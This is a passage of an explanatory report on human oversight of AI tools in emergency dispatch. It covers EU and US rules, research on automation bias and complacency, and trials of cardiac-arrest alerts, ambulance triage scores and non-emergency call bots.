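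Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision in advance, so management by exception could comply as long as the dispatcher has a realistic chance to intervene.

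None of these duties binds emergency centres yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Advice in the United States

US federal agencies have published advice on these tools, but it doesn't bind 911 centres. CISA advises centres to evaluate carefully how AI would affect their operations, security, resilience and ability to work with other systems. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promotes several uses and sets no rule about who must decide. Both agencies call AI a decision-support tool, but that description doesn't require centres to keep a dispatcher in control.

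States may set their own requirements. NCJA's *AI bots help understaffed overworked 911 dispatch centers*, an older article, reports little regulation at the time and only a few states with any framework for AI. That count is out of date, and a general state law on AI may not cover dispatch. Centres can also set their own rules, as Seattle did by giving its dispatchers the final say.

### Conditions for effective oversight

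A right to overrule software is of little use to a dispatcher who can't exercise it. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's involvement improves the decisions, and "effective" if it produces better outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Applied to a dispatcher, they are:

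1. The system gives her a way to intervene and override it, such as a key that recalls the ambulance.
2. She has the information she needs to judge the recommendation, which may mean hearing the call as well as seeing a score.
3. She has the authority to overrule the software, and need not fear punishment when she does.
4. Her intentions fit the role, so that she is trying to protect callers and treat them fairly.

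The fourth condition depends heavily on the employer, though it may sound like a matter of character. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency and issued debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. A dispatch centre that judged its staff only by how quickly they approved recommendations could create the same problem.

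A human decision does not guarantee fairness either. The European Union's paper also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from AI. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. This gives some reason to doubt that a person will catch the discrimination EENA is worried about.

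According to the paper, employers are mostly responsible for meeting the conditions. They should allow enough time for review, which is difficult when they bought the software to save time. They should train operators in how the system works and show them examples of its failures. When an operator misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts and whether the procedures helped her respond in time.

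Keeping the decision with a dispatcher makes her accountable for it, but holding her responsible is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise, her name on the record mainly protects the people who chose the system, and her duty to oversee it can falsely reassure everyone else.

### Several hundred calls about one crash

Insisting on a person for every call is hardest to defend when hundreds of people report the same event. Suppose that 300 people call about a motorway crash within ten minutes, and that a centre has ten call-takers. Even if each call takes only 90 seconds, they can answer about 67 calls in that time. A woman whose husband then collapses joins the end of the queue:

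wait = (300 − 67) / 6.7 calls a minute ≈ 35 minutes

Many of the people ahead of her would hang up, so her actual wait would be shorter. But her husband could die if she waited even a few minutes, and nearly all the callers ahead of her are reporting something the centre's staff already know.

NTIA describes a way to prevent this. Software finds the area producing the most calls, and the phone system plays callers from that area a recorded message with safety instructions. Callers from elsewhere go to a person. In New Orleans, AI helps triage calls when every call-taker is busy, particularly calls from near a known incident. If the message satisfied 270 of the 300 callers, the call-takers could easily handle the remaining 30, and the woman would get through almost at once.

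People who want to keep the decision with a person can accept much of this. They can answer that 300 reports of one crash don't need 300 separate decisions. A supervisor can confirm the incident, choose the area, approve the message and decide when to withdraw it. Software can also move an apparently life-threatening call up the queue for a call-taker to assess. Gürcan similarly argues that early sorting can save human attention for urgent cases without blocking anyone's access to help.

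A supervisor who sends calls from the area around a motorway crash to a recording decides how to treat the callers before any of them has spoken. One may be having a stroke in a flat beside the motorway, and the two-hundredth person to report the crash may be the only one who saw a second car go down the embankment. The recording therefore has to offer a quick way to reach a call-taker, and calls have to go to a person by default whenever the software's result is uncertain.

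That safeguard uses up some of the time saved. In the example, even with no other calls coming in, a queue would form if more than about 67 of the 300 callers (22%) asked for a person. If a third of them asked, the wait at the end of the ten minutes would be about five minutes instead of 35. To keep it that short, the message would have to be clear enough for most people to hang up without speaking to anyone.

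## The case that a human check fails when attention goes

A supervisor who plays a recorded message to 300 callers and a dispatcher who can recall an ambulance protect people only if they notice when the software is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that operators stay attentive enough to do this. They think a dispatcher who only confirms the software's choices will eventually confirm them without looking. The ambulance would still wait for her keystroke, but the wait would no longer provide the protection that justified it.

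Even a diligent, well-trained dispatcher can stop paying attention to a check that almost never finds anything wrong, as most people would.

### From checking to confirming

The process starts with software that works so well that checking it rarely turns up a mistake. In the earlier example, about one in 940 of the calls that the cardiac-arrest panel left unflagged was an arrest. Suppose the dispatcher spends 20 seconds on extra questions in each unflagged call, and always recognises an arrest when she asks. She would spend more than five hours on those questions for each arrest she finds. If she takes 60 unflagged calls a shift, she would find an arrest about once in 16 shifts. If the software's sensitivity were 99% instead of 90%, she would find one about once in 157 shifts, which is most of a working year.

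The dispatcher's attention then moves to work where it gets results. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and proposed a single attention-based model of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. They found that complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A dispatcher has an address to type and a crew on the radio. If she neglects either, somebody complains within seconds, but she can neglect the panel for weeks without consequence.

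Knowing about the risk may do little to keep people attentive. Kahn and colleagues recount that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

Rare errors also become harder to see. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they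 are, just as they can press an approval key without checking what they are approving.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. A dispatch program could do this by covering a shortage in one district with crews from a neighboring one. Every call would still get an ambulance, and the dispatcher might see nothing unusual until the second district ran out too.

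A dispatcher who only approves the system's choices also loses her picture of the situation. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind their own predictions and decisions more than the raw readings. In the same way, a dispatcher who has chosen every ambulance since six o'clock knows that the north of the city is thinly covered and that one crew is about to leave the hospital. If she has only approved the choices, she may have seen the same facts on the screen without putting them together.

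Skill in the manual task declines more slowly than attention. People recall knowledge best when they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the result, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would never acquire. If dispatch follows the same pattern, a centre's results could look good for years after it buys the software, then get worse as its experienced staff retire.

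When an operator has to take over, it is usually because something has gone wrong. She then needs more skill and a lighter workload than on an average day, but is likely to have neither. For example, a storm that cuts the data link to the dispatch program also fills the queue with calls, and a dispatcher who must respond at once has to rely on the little she knows.

Bainbridge also argued that even a fully alert operator can't check in real time that the software is following its rules correctly, because a service installs it to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The argument is strong for choosing the best of 40 moving ambulances, but weaker when the dispatcher knows something the software doesn't, as when the police call handler heard shouting in the background.

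The half-hour limit fits an analyst watching wildfire cameras on a quiet day, but a dispatcher on a busy night talks to people continuously, so competition between tasks is probably the greater danger. However, Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that operators left most of the assignments to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review that found automation bias even in people with a single task. A heavy workload may be enough to produce inattention, but people can also become inattentive without one.

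Bainbridge wrote that failures which unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, but she objected to leaving a person in charge of an automated system without the means to control it. Earthquake warning systems send alerts without human approval for much the same reason that she wanted automatic responses to fast failures.

### Green on oversight policies

If attention fades in this way, a rule that requires a human check could do harm as well as too little good. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some insist that a person keep discretion to overrule it, and some ask for human involvement that is "meaningful". By oversight, Green means a person's judgement at the moment the software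 produces a particular result. His argument runs as follows:

1. These policies let a government use software in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees each one.
2. The condition protects the public only if people can do the overseeing.
3. Most of the research suggests that they can't do it reliably.
4. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it still makes the software acceptable to lawmakers and the public.
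5. Agencies adopt faulty software that they might otherwise have rejected, and when it does harm, they and the vendors can pass responsibility down to the operator.

The fourth step is Green's claim that a useless check is worse than none, because without it someone would have had to ask whether the software was good enough. In an op-ed excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he extends the warning to "meaningful" human involvement.

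The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the evidence for that step doesn't come from dispatch rooms. Green mainly discusses courts, welfare offices and child protection, where an official may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, or never learn it. A dispatcher can hear from the crew within minutes, which should help her judge the software's alerts. But it won't help with calls where neither she nor the software saw a reason to send anyone.

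Green wants an agency to justify the software in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let software decide alone. Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error, but call automation bias a tractable problem that designers, employers and users can each reduce.

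### Blame and the nearest operator

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result of Green's fifth step the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology.

Her argument starts from the fact that many people share control over what an automated system does, including its designers, the managers who bought it and whoever set its thresholds. The operator has only a small part of that control but is the last person to touch the decision. After an accident, people look for someone who could have stopped it, and they find the operator's name on the record. The operator therefore gets more of the blame than a small share of the control justifies. The people who could have fixed the system get less blame, so they have less reason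 to fix it.

Kahn and colleagues describe a case that fits this argument, although it involved neither AI nor an operator appointed to check the system. Because of a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement. People who trusted the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

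### Weak and strong automation bias

So far the dispatcher has failed by not looking. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that people also follow software after they have looked. They call it weak automation bias when someone follows the software's cue, or its silence, without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. Strong automation bias is following the cue even after attending to that evidence. Both forms can lead to errors of omission or commission:

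| | Weak: she doesn't look for the evidence | Strong: she has the evidence and sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error | The panel stays dark, and she never asks about breathing | She hears gasping and suspects an arrest, but codes a faint because the panel is dark |
| Commission error | The panel lights up, and she starts CPR instructions without asking whether the patient is awake | The caller says the patient is talking, and she continues because the panel is lit |

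The weak form closely resembles complacency, and the attention account explains it well. The strong form is harder to explain this way, because the dispatcher in the right-hand column was listening. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute it to overtrust, meaning more trust than the software's abilities warrant. They also report Parasuraman and Manzey's caution that few studies show whether people who make commission errors give the contrary evidence too little weight or barely take it in. If overtrust is a large part of the problem, a centre could keep its operators attentive and still get decisions that merely repeat the software's.

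Weak bias is also a different wrong. It is a form of negligence, because the operator exposed someone else to an avoidable risk by taking too little care. This applies only if the evidence was accessible to her. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if a person with the right expertise could recognise it with proper effort, but not if the workload or screen design puts it out of practical reach. A dispatcher with four calls waiting and ten seconds to cancel may therefore not be guilty of automation bias. This condition helps counter the moral crumple zone by directing the investigation to the person who set the ten-second limit.

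Jovchevski and colleagues make two objections to strong bias. The first is that it compromises the operator's autonomy. In their example, a radiologist sees two well-known warning signs of cancer and believes a nodule is probably not benign, but acts against that belief and sends the patient home because the software rates the nodule benign. They admit that this objection doesn't cover an operator who is unsure of her own judgement and sincerely trusts the software more. For her case they offer a weaker argument, that if her trust never falls, however many errors she sees, she no longer controls it.

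The second charge matters more in an emergency. The service keeps a person in the decision so that someone will weigh the reasons in each particular case and answer for them. A dispatcher who defers because the software is usually right has a reason to trust the software, but not one drawn from this patient's case. Jovchevski and colleagues even suggest that an error made this way is morally more troubling than the same error by a system with full authority to decide. The patient's family might not see the difference, but the charge explains why a dispatcher who defers in this way can't give the kind of account that was supposed to justify keeping her in charge.

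### Software that is right more often than the checker

Checking less can be the right response to good software. If the panel recognises arrests better than the dispatcher does, she may save more patients by trusting it and giving her attention to something else. A check is worth making when

e × q × L > c

where e is the chance that the software is wrong on this call, q the chance that the check catches the error, L the harm that catching it prevents, and c the cost of the check, including the delay to other callers.

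In the example, e is about 1 in 940 for an unflagged call, and q is 1 because the dispatcher always recognises an arrest when she asks. The earlier comparison of cardiac-arrest patients gives a rough L of 12.5 percentage points, the amount by which survival was higher with bystander CPR than without, although CPR may not account for all of the difference. On those figures, the extra questions save one life in about 7,500 calls, or 42 hours of questioning. Most services would accept using a week of one dispatcher's time to save a life. With a sensitivity of 99%, saving one life takes about 420 hours of questioning, and if other callers are waiting during those hours, stopping the routine check could well be right.

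So the objection holds for some software, but the problem remains. At 42 hours per life saved, the check is clearly worth making, but the dispatcher finds an arrest only once in 16 shifts. Most of those patients will die anyway, so she may work for months before her questions save anyone. She learns from this to stop checking long before the service would want her to.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when software clearly outperforms people at something they can't verify in time. But they dispute the claim that an operator who doubts herself is never biased when she defers. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, yet he accepts its score for an applicant with that kind of irregular income. He has a specific reason to trust the system less in this case. A dispatcher would be in the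 same position if she knew that the panel did badly on calls through an interpreter and still followed it on one.

Without such a reason, it is hard to tell bias from good sense in a single decision. In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues offer as evidence of strong bias, pathologists replaced their own estimate with the software's in 67 of 560 cases. The switch made the result worse in 38 cases and better in 29. The pathologists trusted the software somewhat too much, but if they had never deferred to it, they would have missed those 29 improvements.

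### Two imperfect checkers

A dispatcher and a panel may also do better together than either does alone, even if her attention has slipped. For cardiac arrests,

share recognised = (s × a) + ((1 − s) × h)

where s is the software's sensitivity, a the share of its correct alerts that the dispatcher acts on, and h the share of its misses that she catches herself. In the larger analysis of past calls described earlier, the software recognised 84.1% of arrests and dispatchers 72.5%. With the software's figure for s, three invented dispatchers would get these results:

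| Dispatcher | a | h | Arrests recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, and as good on the software's misses as on other calls | 100% | 72.5% | 95.6% |
| Accepts whatever the panel shows | 100% | 0% | 84.1% |
| Inattentive, and dismisses one correct alert in ten | 90% | 10% | 77.3% |

The first row is the best case for keeping a person involved. It is probably too favourable, because an arrest that the software misses may sound ordinary to everybody. The second row illustrates the human-factors complaint, since the dispatcher and software together do exactly as well as the software alone, but later. In the third row they do worse than the software alone, though still better than the 72.5% that dispatchers managed by themselves. A dispatcher who dismisses one correct alert in ten has to catch about 53% of the software's misses to make up for it.

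This rules out the most sweeping version of the complaint. As long as the dispatcher acts on every correct alert, catching even a few of the cases the system misses is better than catching none. But she catches them by listening to the caller when no alert is showing, which she could also do under management by exception. An approval key doesn't help her catch misses. It helps only when she rejects false alerts, so it has no benefit if she approves every alert.

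### Evidence that would decide between them

Accuracy tests that compare software with dispatchers can't settle this, because they measure s but not a or h. A useful trial would test the software alone, dispatchers alone and the two together on similar calls, and count delays and wasted journeys as well as recognised arrests. A short trial would miss most of what Bainbridge feared, because a dispatcher in her first week with a new panel is curious about it and still has all her old skills. Measuring h after a year would be more informative, with a separate measurement for recruits who have never worked without the panel.

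Recordings could help to separate the two forms of bias. If the dispatcher never asked about breathing, she didn't check. If she asked, heard that the patient was gasping and still coded a faint, more vigilance would not have helped, and the centre should find out why she trusted the panel over the caller. Approval within half a second of a proposal also shows a failure to check, since nobody can weigh an address, a complaint and three possible crews that quickly.

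Critics of human checks would be largely right if h fell close to zero within months and operators gave approvals faster than anyone could read. If experienced operators kept catching a fair share of the software's misses and most of their overrides were right, the critics would be wrong, at least about dispatch. Green wants the agency to produce such evidence before adopting the software, when a bad result could still stop the purchase.

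## Does faster software bring faster help from a dispatch centre?

A centre could gather the kind of evidence Green asks for by showing dispatchers the software's alerts on some calls and hiding them on others. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) did this at Copenhagen's ambulance service in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, using the same model as in the analysis of 108,607 past calls described earlier.

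### The Copenhagen trial

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software analysed live audio from emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number generator assigned the call to one of two groups. In the first, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the second, the software only recorded when it would have raised the alert. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

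The generator assigned 5,242 calls. The researchers excluded 4,283 because the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry did not confirm an arrest, and another 305 for other reasons, for example because someone had started CPR before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% | .15 |
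| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | .47 |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. (The paper's own results table prints 93.7% for the first figure, but 296 of 318 is 93.1%.)

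The software was faster than the dispatchers, as it had been on past calls. In the group that could see its alerts, the alert came after 1.39 minutes on average, about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. Dispatchers in the other group, whose alerts were hidden, recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert. Seeing the alert therefore gave dispatchers almost none of the software's head start.

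### Why a dispatcher might discount the alert

Most of the alerts were false, although the software had respectable accuracy figures. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were for arrests, or about one in 152. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, so

real alerts = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts = 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,366

positive predictive value = 944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

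Dispatchers using their own judgement recognised 77.5% of arrests, fewer than the software did, but when they suspected an arrest they were right 55.8% of the time. An alert was therefore much weaker evidence of an arrest than a colleague's suspicion.

Even 17.8% overstates how useful the alerts were, because many of the correct ones concerned arrests the dispatcher had already recognised or was about to recognise. An alert could change the outcome only if it contradicted the dispatcher's judgement. Dispatchers missed 22 of the arrests for which they saw an alert and 32 of those for which the trial hid it. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would have recognised these 54 arrests if they had obeyed every alert. However, 1,519 of the false alerts concerned patients to whom the dispatcher had not sent the full cardiac-arrest response. When the software and the dispatcher disagreed,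 the software was therefore right about 54 times in 1,573, or once in 29. This is a rough figure, since the two counts don't come from exactly the same set of calls.

A dispatcher could have learned something like this from experience, though she wouldn't have worked it out at her desk. The centre showed about five alerts a day, and about one of them was real. If she had checked patients' breathing after several alerts and found nothing wrong each time, she had some reason to finish her own questions before acting on the next alert.

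Whether the dispatchers' scepticism amounted to disuse depends on how many extra journeys following the alerts would have required. Sending the full response to every alert would have added 1,519 journeys with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 journeys for each additional arrest recognised. If recognition raised survival by the 12.5 percentage points assumed in the previous section, recognising the 54 additional arrests would have meant about seven more survivors in 16 months. This estimate is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the callers in the trial got CPR instructions. But many ambulance services would accept 225 extra journeys to save a life, so the scepticism may have been a mistake for the service even though it was reasonable for each dispatcher.

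Instead of sending two vehicles, a dispatcher could have responded to the alert by asking again whether the patient was breathing normally, which takes a few seconds and ties up no crew. The trial's instructions gave dispatchers only the options of ignoring the alert or launching the full response. A prompt to ask one question might have met less resistance, though it would not have helped when the caller gave a misleading answer.

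### What the trial leaves open

The trial provides stronger evidence that these alerts did not save time than that they did not improve recognition. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for an improvement of ten percentage points, based on the gap between software and dispatchers in past calls. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The observed difference of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

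The starting recognition rate was so high because only calls that the software had flagged could enter the trial, and those were probably easier for dispatchers to recognise too. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all the arrests in the period. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar rate, 79%, from an earlier systematic review, in which rates ranged from 46% to 98%. A centre near the bottom of that range has more to gain from alerts, provided its dispatchers act on them.

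The trial gives no reliable figure for h, the share of the software's misses that a dispatcher catches herself. The software flagged 85% of all arrests, and dispatchers recognised about 92% of the flagged arrests in the analysis. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that recognised, flagged arrests made up 78% of the total, slightly more than the 77.5% that dispatchers recognised overall. Taken literally, this means they caught none of the arrests that the software missed. More likely, the researchers counted recognition differently for the two groups, since evaluators listened only to recordings of arrests that the software had flagged.

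Removing 4,588 calls after randomisation probably did little to bias the comparison, because a registry decided which calls were arrests, whichever group they were in, and the share of false alerts was similar in both. But the trial's outcomes cover only confirmed arrests, so they leave out the burden of false alerts. Dispatchers saw 2,122 of these, and nobody measured how much time they took from other callers.

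The servers were too small for the load, so the software missed a quarter of the 226,130 calls that came in. Blomberg and colleagues found that the downtime was random and didn't affect the comparison. But a blank screen could mean an ordinary call, a hidden alert or a server fault, which may have kept dispatchers from becoming complacent when no alert appeared. They also had less chance to make the alerts part of their routine, and the researchers wrote that they should have given dispatchers more training. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and then done better on the calls without them, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

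### Newer software and stroke alerts

The Copenhagen model predates recent large language models, so a current system might well raise fewer false alerts. For half of its alerts to be real cardiac arrests, with the same sensitivity and the same share of calls involving an arrest, it would need a specificity of about 99.4%, nearly as high as the dispatchers' 99.6%.

No randomised trial has yet shown what better software would do for cardiac arrest. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) included 18 studies from a search of six databases up to 8 August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish trial of ambulance priority. Eleven studies developed a model and tested it on past records, but none of these eleven tested the model on independent data from elsewhere.

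In one of the more recent reviewed evaluations of cardiac-arrest software, the software recognised arrests in a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers in 94. This 22-second lead is almost the same as the one in Copenhagen, which made no difference. Another evaluation examined the errors of a system in use and found that the arrests the system missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. Such calls also mislead people. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that the barriers to recognition that studies mentioned most were the patient's breathing status and agonal breathing, the gasps that can continue after the heart stops. This overlap makes a dispatcher less likely to catch what the software misses.

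Newer models can also extract more information from call-takers' notes. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) describes a model developed on 28,332 dispatch records from Nanning in China and tested on 10,191 from the following year. The 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk included 32.1% of those who died or were in critical condition. But this was another test on past records, and a model that depends on the call-taker's notes can't provide a warning until they have been written.

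Stroke is a promising candidate for alerts because call-takers miss so many cases. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) compared a model with call-takers in Copenhagen. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the model recognised 63.0% of strokes and the call-takers 52.7%. Its positive predictive value was also higher, at 24.9% against 17.1%. The cardiac-arrest software was also more sensitive than call-takers, but it gave many more false alerts. Call-takers would therefore have less reason to discount the stroke model's alerts, although it would still miss more than a third of strokes.

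In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, a Norwegian team (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) has since evaluated a similar tool, which they present as exploratory. Both studies are retrospective, and neither of the randomised trials in Lee and colleagues' review concerned stroke. Given the Copenhagen result, a tool's better score on past calls is weak evidence that it would help working call-takers recognise strokes sooner.

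### Choosing between waiting patients

The Swedish trial now has results, and they are more encouraging. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two regions that share 32 ambulances at peak hours. Dispatchers there sometimes have several low-priority patients waiting when one ambulance becomes free. In the trial, the dispatcher selected these patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of these situations, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, calculated from details such as the patient's age, the answers to the nurse's questions and the nurse's notes. The dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to the patient they thought needed it most.

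The researchers judged the choice using the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and temperature. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score was highest when the crew took the measurements, or if the patients' scores tied.

| | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Situations analysed | 660 | 585 |
| Correct choice | 68.3% | 62.5% |
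| Dispatcher chose the patient with the highest risk score | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch, chosen patient | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |
| Median total time to dispatch, chosen patient | 29 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Median total time to dispatch, all patients | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers beat chance by about seven percentage points on their own and by nearly 13 with the software. The odds ratio for a correct choice with the software versus without it was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63).

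This is one of the few direct measurements of software shortening the time to dispatch. In the formula for arrival times, the ambulance was already free, so the only remaining wait was for the dispatcher's decision, which took less than half as long with the software. But patients as a whole waited just as long as before, because the software added no ambulances and mainly changed which patient got the next one.

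The results for both accuracy and time call for caution. Spangler and colleagues ended the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to include it in a doctoral thesis. They had to estimate some missing vital signs, and they report that changing the random numbers used in the estimates could change whether the main result was significant. They also did not decide to compare dispatch times until after the trial had begun. Dispatchers knew when the score was hidden, and some may have repeated the comparison in the hope of seeing it. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial. Better choices among low-priority patients also do not show that more of them survived.

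The Swedish dispatchers followed the software much more readily than the Danish ones, probably because the two systems did different jobs. The Swedish dispatchers requested a recommendation when they had to choose a patient anyway. Following it required no extra ambulance, and a wrong choice delayed a patient whom a nurse had already judged not to be urgent. The Copenhagen alert interrupted calls and was usually false, and following it meant sending the most resource-intensive response available.

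Disuse nevertheless occurred in Sweden too. If the dispatchers had always followed the score, they would have been correct 72.2% of the time, so on balance they made worse choices by departing from it. The screen also showed in red or orange whether the software was confident. Its recommendations were correct in 78.5% of the confident cases and 67.4% of the others, yet dispatchers followed both about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). They would have had a better chance of improving on the software if they had overruled only its less confident recommendations, but the colour code alone did not get them to do that.

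### Less use in complex events

Dispatchers may also use software less in harder cases. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), an Israeli study, analysed how ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns vehicles to medical emergencies. As events became more complex, dispatchers were more likely to choose the vehicle themselves. Bainbridge quoted a similar observation about operators under heavy loads.

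According to the study, a main reason for buying such systems is to help with complex situations. If dispatchers don't use them in those situations, most of the time saved will be in simple events, where choosing the nearest free ambulance by hand was probably already quick. The average saving per call could then look respectable even if the systems save no time when several vehicles have to go to the same accident.

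Lower use isn't necessarily disuse, however, since the dispatcher may have information that the system lacks. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes how specialists pick out the calls that need a critical-care team. They decide whether to open a call from the list, then whether the details justify looking further, and finally, after listening to the call or sometimes watching video from the scene, whether to send a team. Each step adds information, and news such as a change in which teams are available can interrupt the process at any point. Software that worked only from the call's category and location would be using what the dispatcher knew at the beginning, though in a simple event there may be nothing more to learn.

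A centre could tell disuse from good judgement by recording the vehicle the system proposed whenever a dispatcher chose another, and comparing the expected arrival times. If the manual choices in complex events were regularly slower and had no other advantage, such as keeping a district covered, the dispatchers would be losing time by distrusting the system. The study stresses transparency and trust, but trust would help only if the system made good choices in complex events.

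### Routine calls and the 911 queue

Software can also speed up help without taking any part in an emergency call. If it answers questions about parking or police records, a call-taker is more likely to be free when somebody rings 911. The saving depends on how often 911 callers find everyone busy. If calls arrive at random and 911 calls go to the front of the queue,

mean 911 wait = P × s / (n − e)

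where P is the chance that every call-taker is busy, s the average length of a call, n the number of call-takers and e the number whom 911 calls alone would keep busy on average. P comes from the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing telephone lines.

Anoka County, Minnesota, gets about 1,100 calls a day, according to CBS News' *Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls*, and two thirds of them are not emergencies. The table applies that share to an invented centre where calls last three minutes on average.

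| Situation | Call-takers | 911 callers who find everyone busy | Mean 911 wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hour with 90 calls | 6 | 42% | 17 seconds |
| Same hour, software answers 30 of the 60 routine calls | 6 | 10% | 4 seconds |
| Same hour and software, two fewer call-takers | 4 | 51% | 37 seconds |
| Quiet hour with 30 calls | 6 | 0.5% | under 1 second |

Software that handles half the routine calls saves 911 callers 13 seconds in the busy hour, which is more than the Copenhagen alerts achieved. It saves almost nothing in the quiet hour, when callers hardly wait. If the centre leaves two posts empty because it has the software, callers wait more than twice as long as they did without it. A large cut in routine calls can therefore be followed by faster 911 service, slower service or no change.

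Most published figures describe workload, not waiting times. In *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, Taylor relays a report by the local station K8 News that a voice agent called Lezle cut dispatchers' load of non-emergency calls in Craighead County, Arkansas, by 56% in 30 days. Lezle took close to 5,000 calls and handled more than half without a dispatcher, which saved 70 hours of work. If those hours fell within the same 30 days, the saving was about two hours and twenty minutes a day, or a tenth of one post staffed around the clock. That is useful to a small centre, but much less than the 56% figure suggests.

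Other places report savings of similar size:

| Where | Reported effect | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Craighead County, Arkansas | 56% fewer non-emergency calls for dispatchers; 70 hours saved | the dispatch centre, through local television |
| Sparks, Nevada | 25% of non-emergency calls answered; 50 hours of talk time in two weeks | the police department |
| Norfolk, Virginia | over 40% of non-emergency calls handled | the city's 911 manager |
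| Arlington County, Virginia | 5,250 fewer non-emergency calls a month on the emergency line | county officials |
| Customers of the vendor Aurelian | about three quarters of non-emergency calls handled; about three hours a day saved | the vendor |

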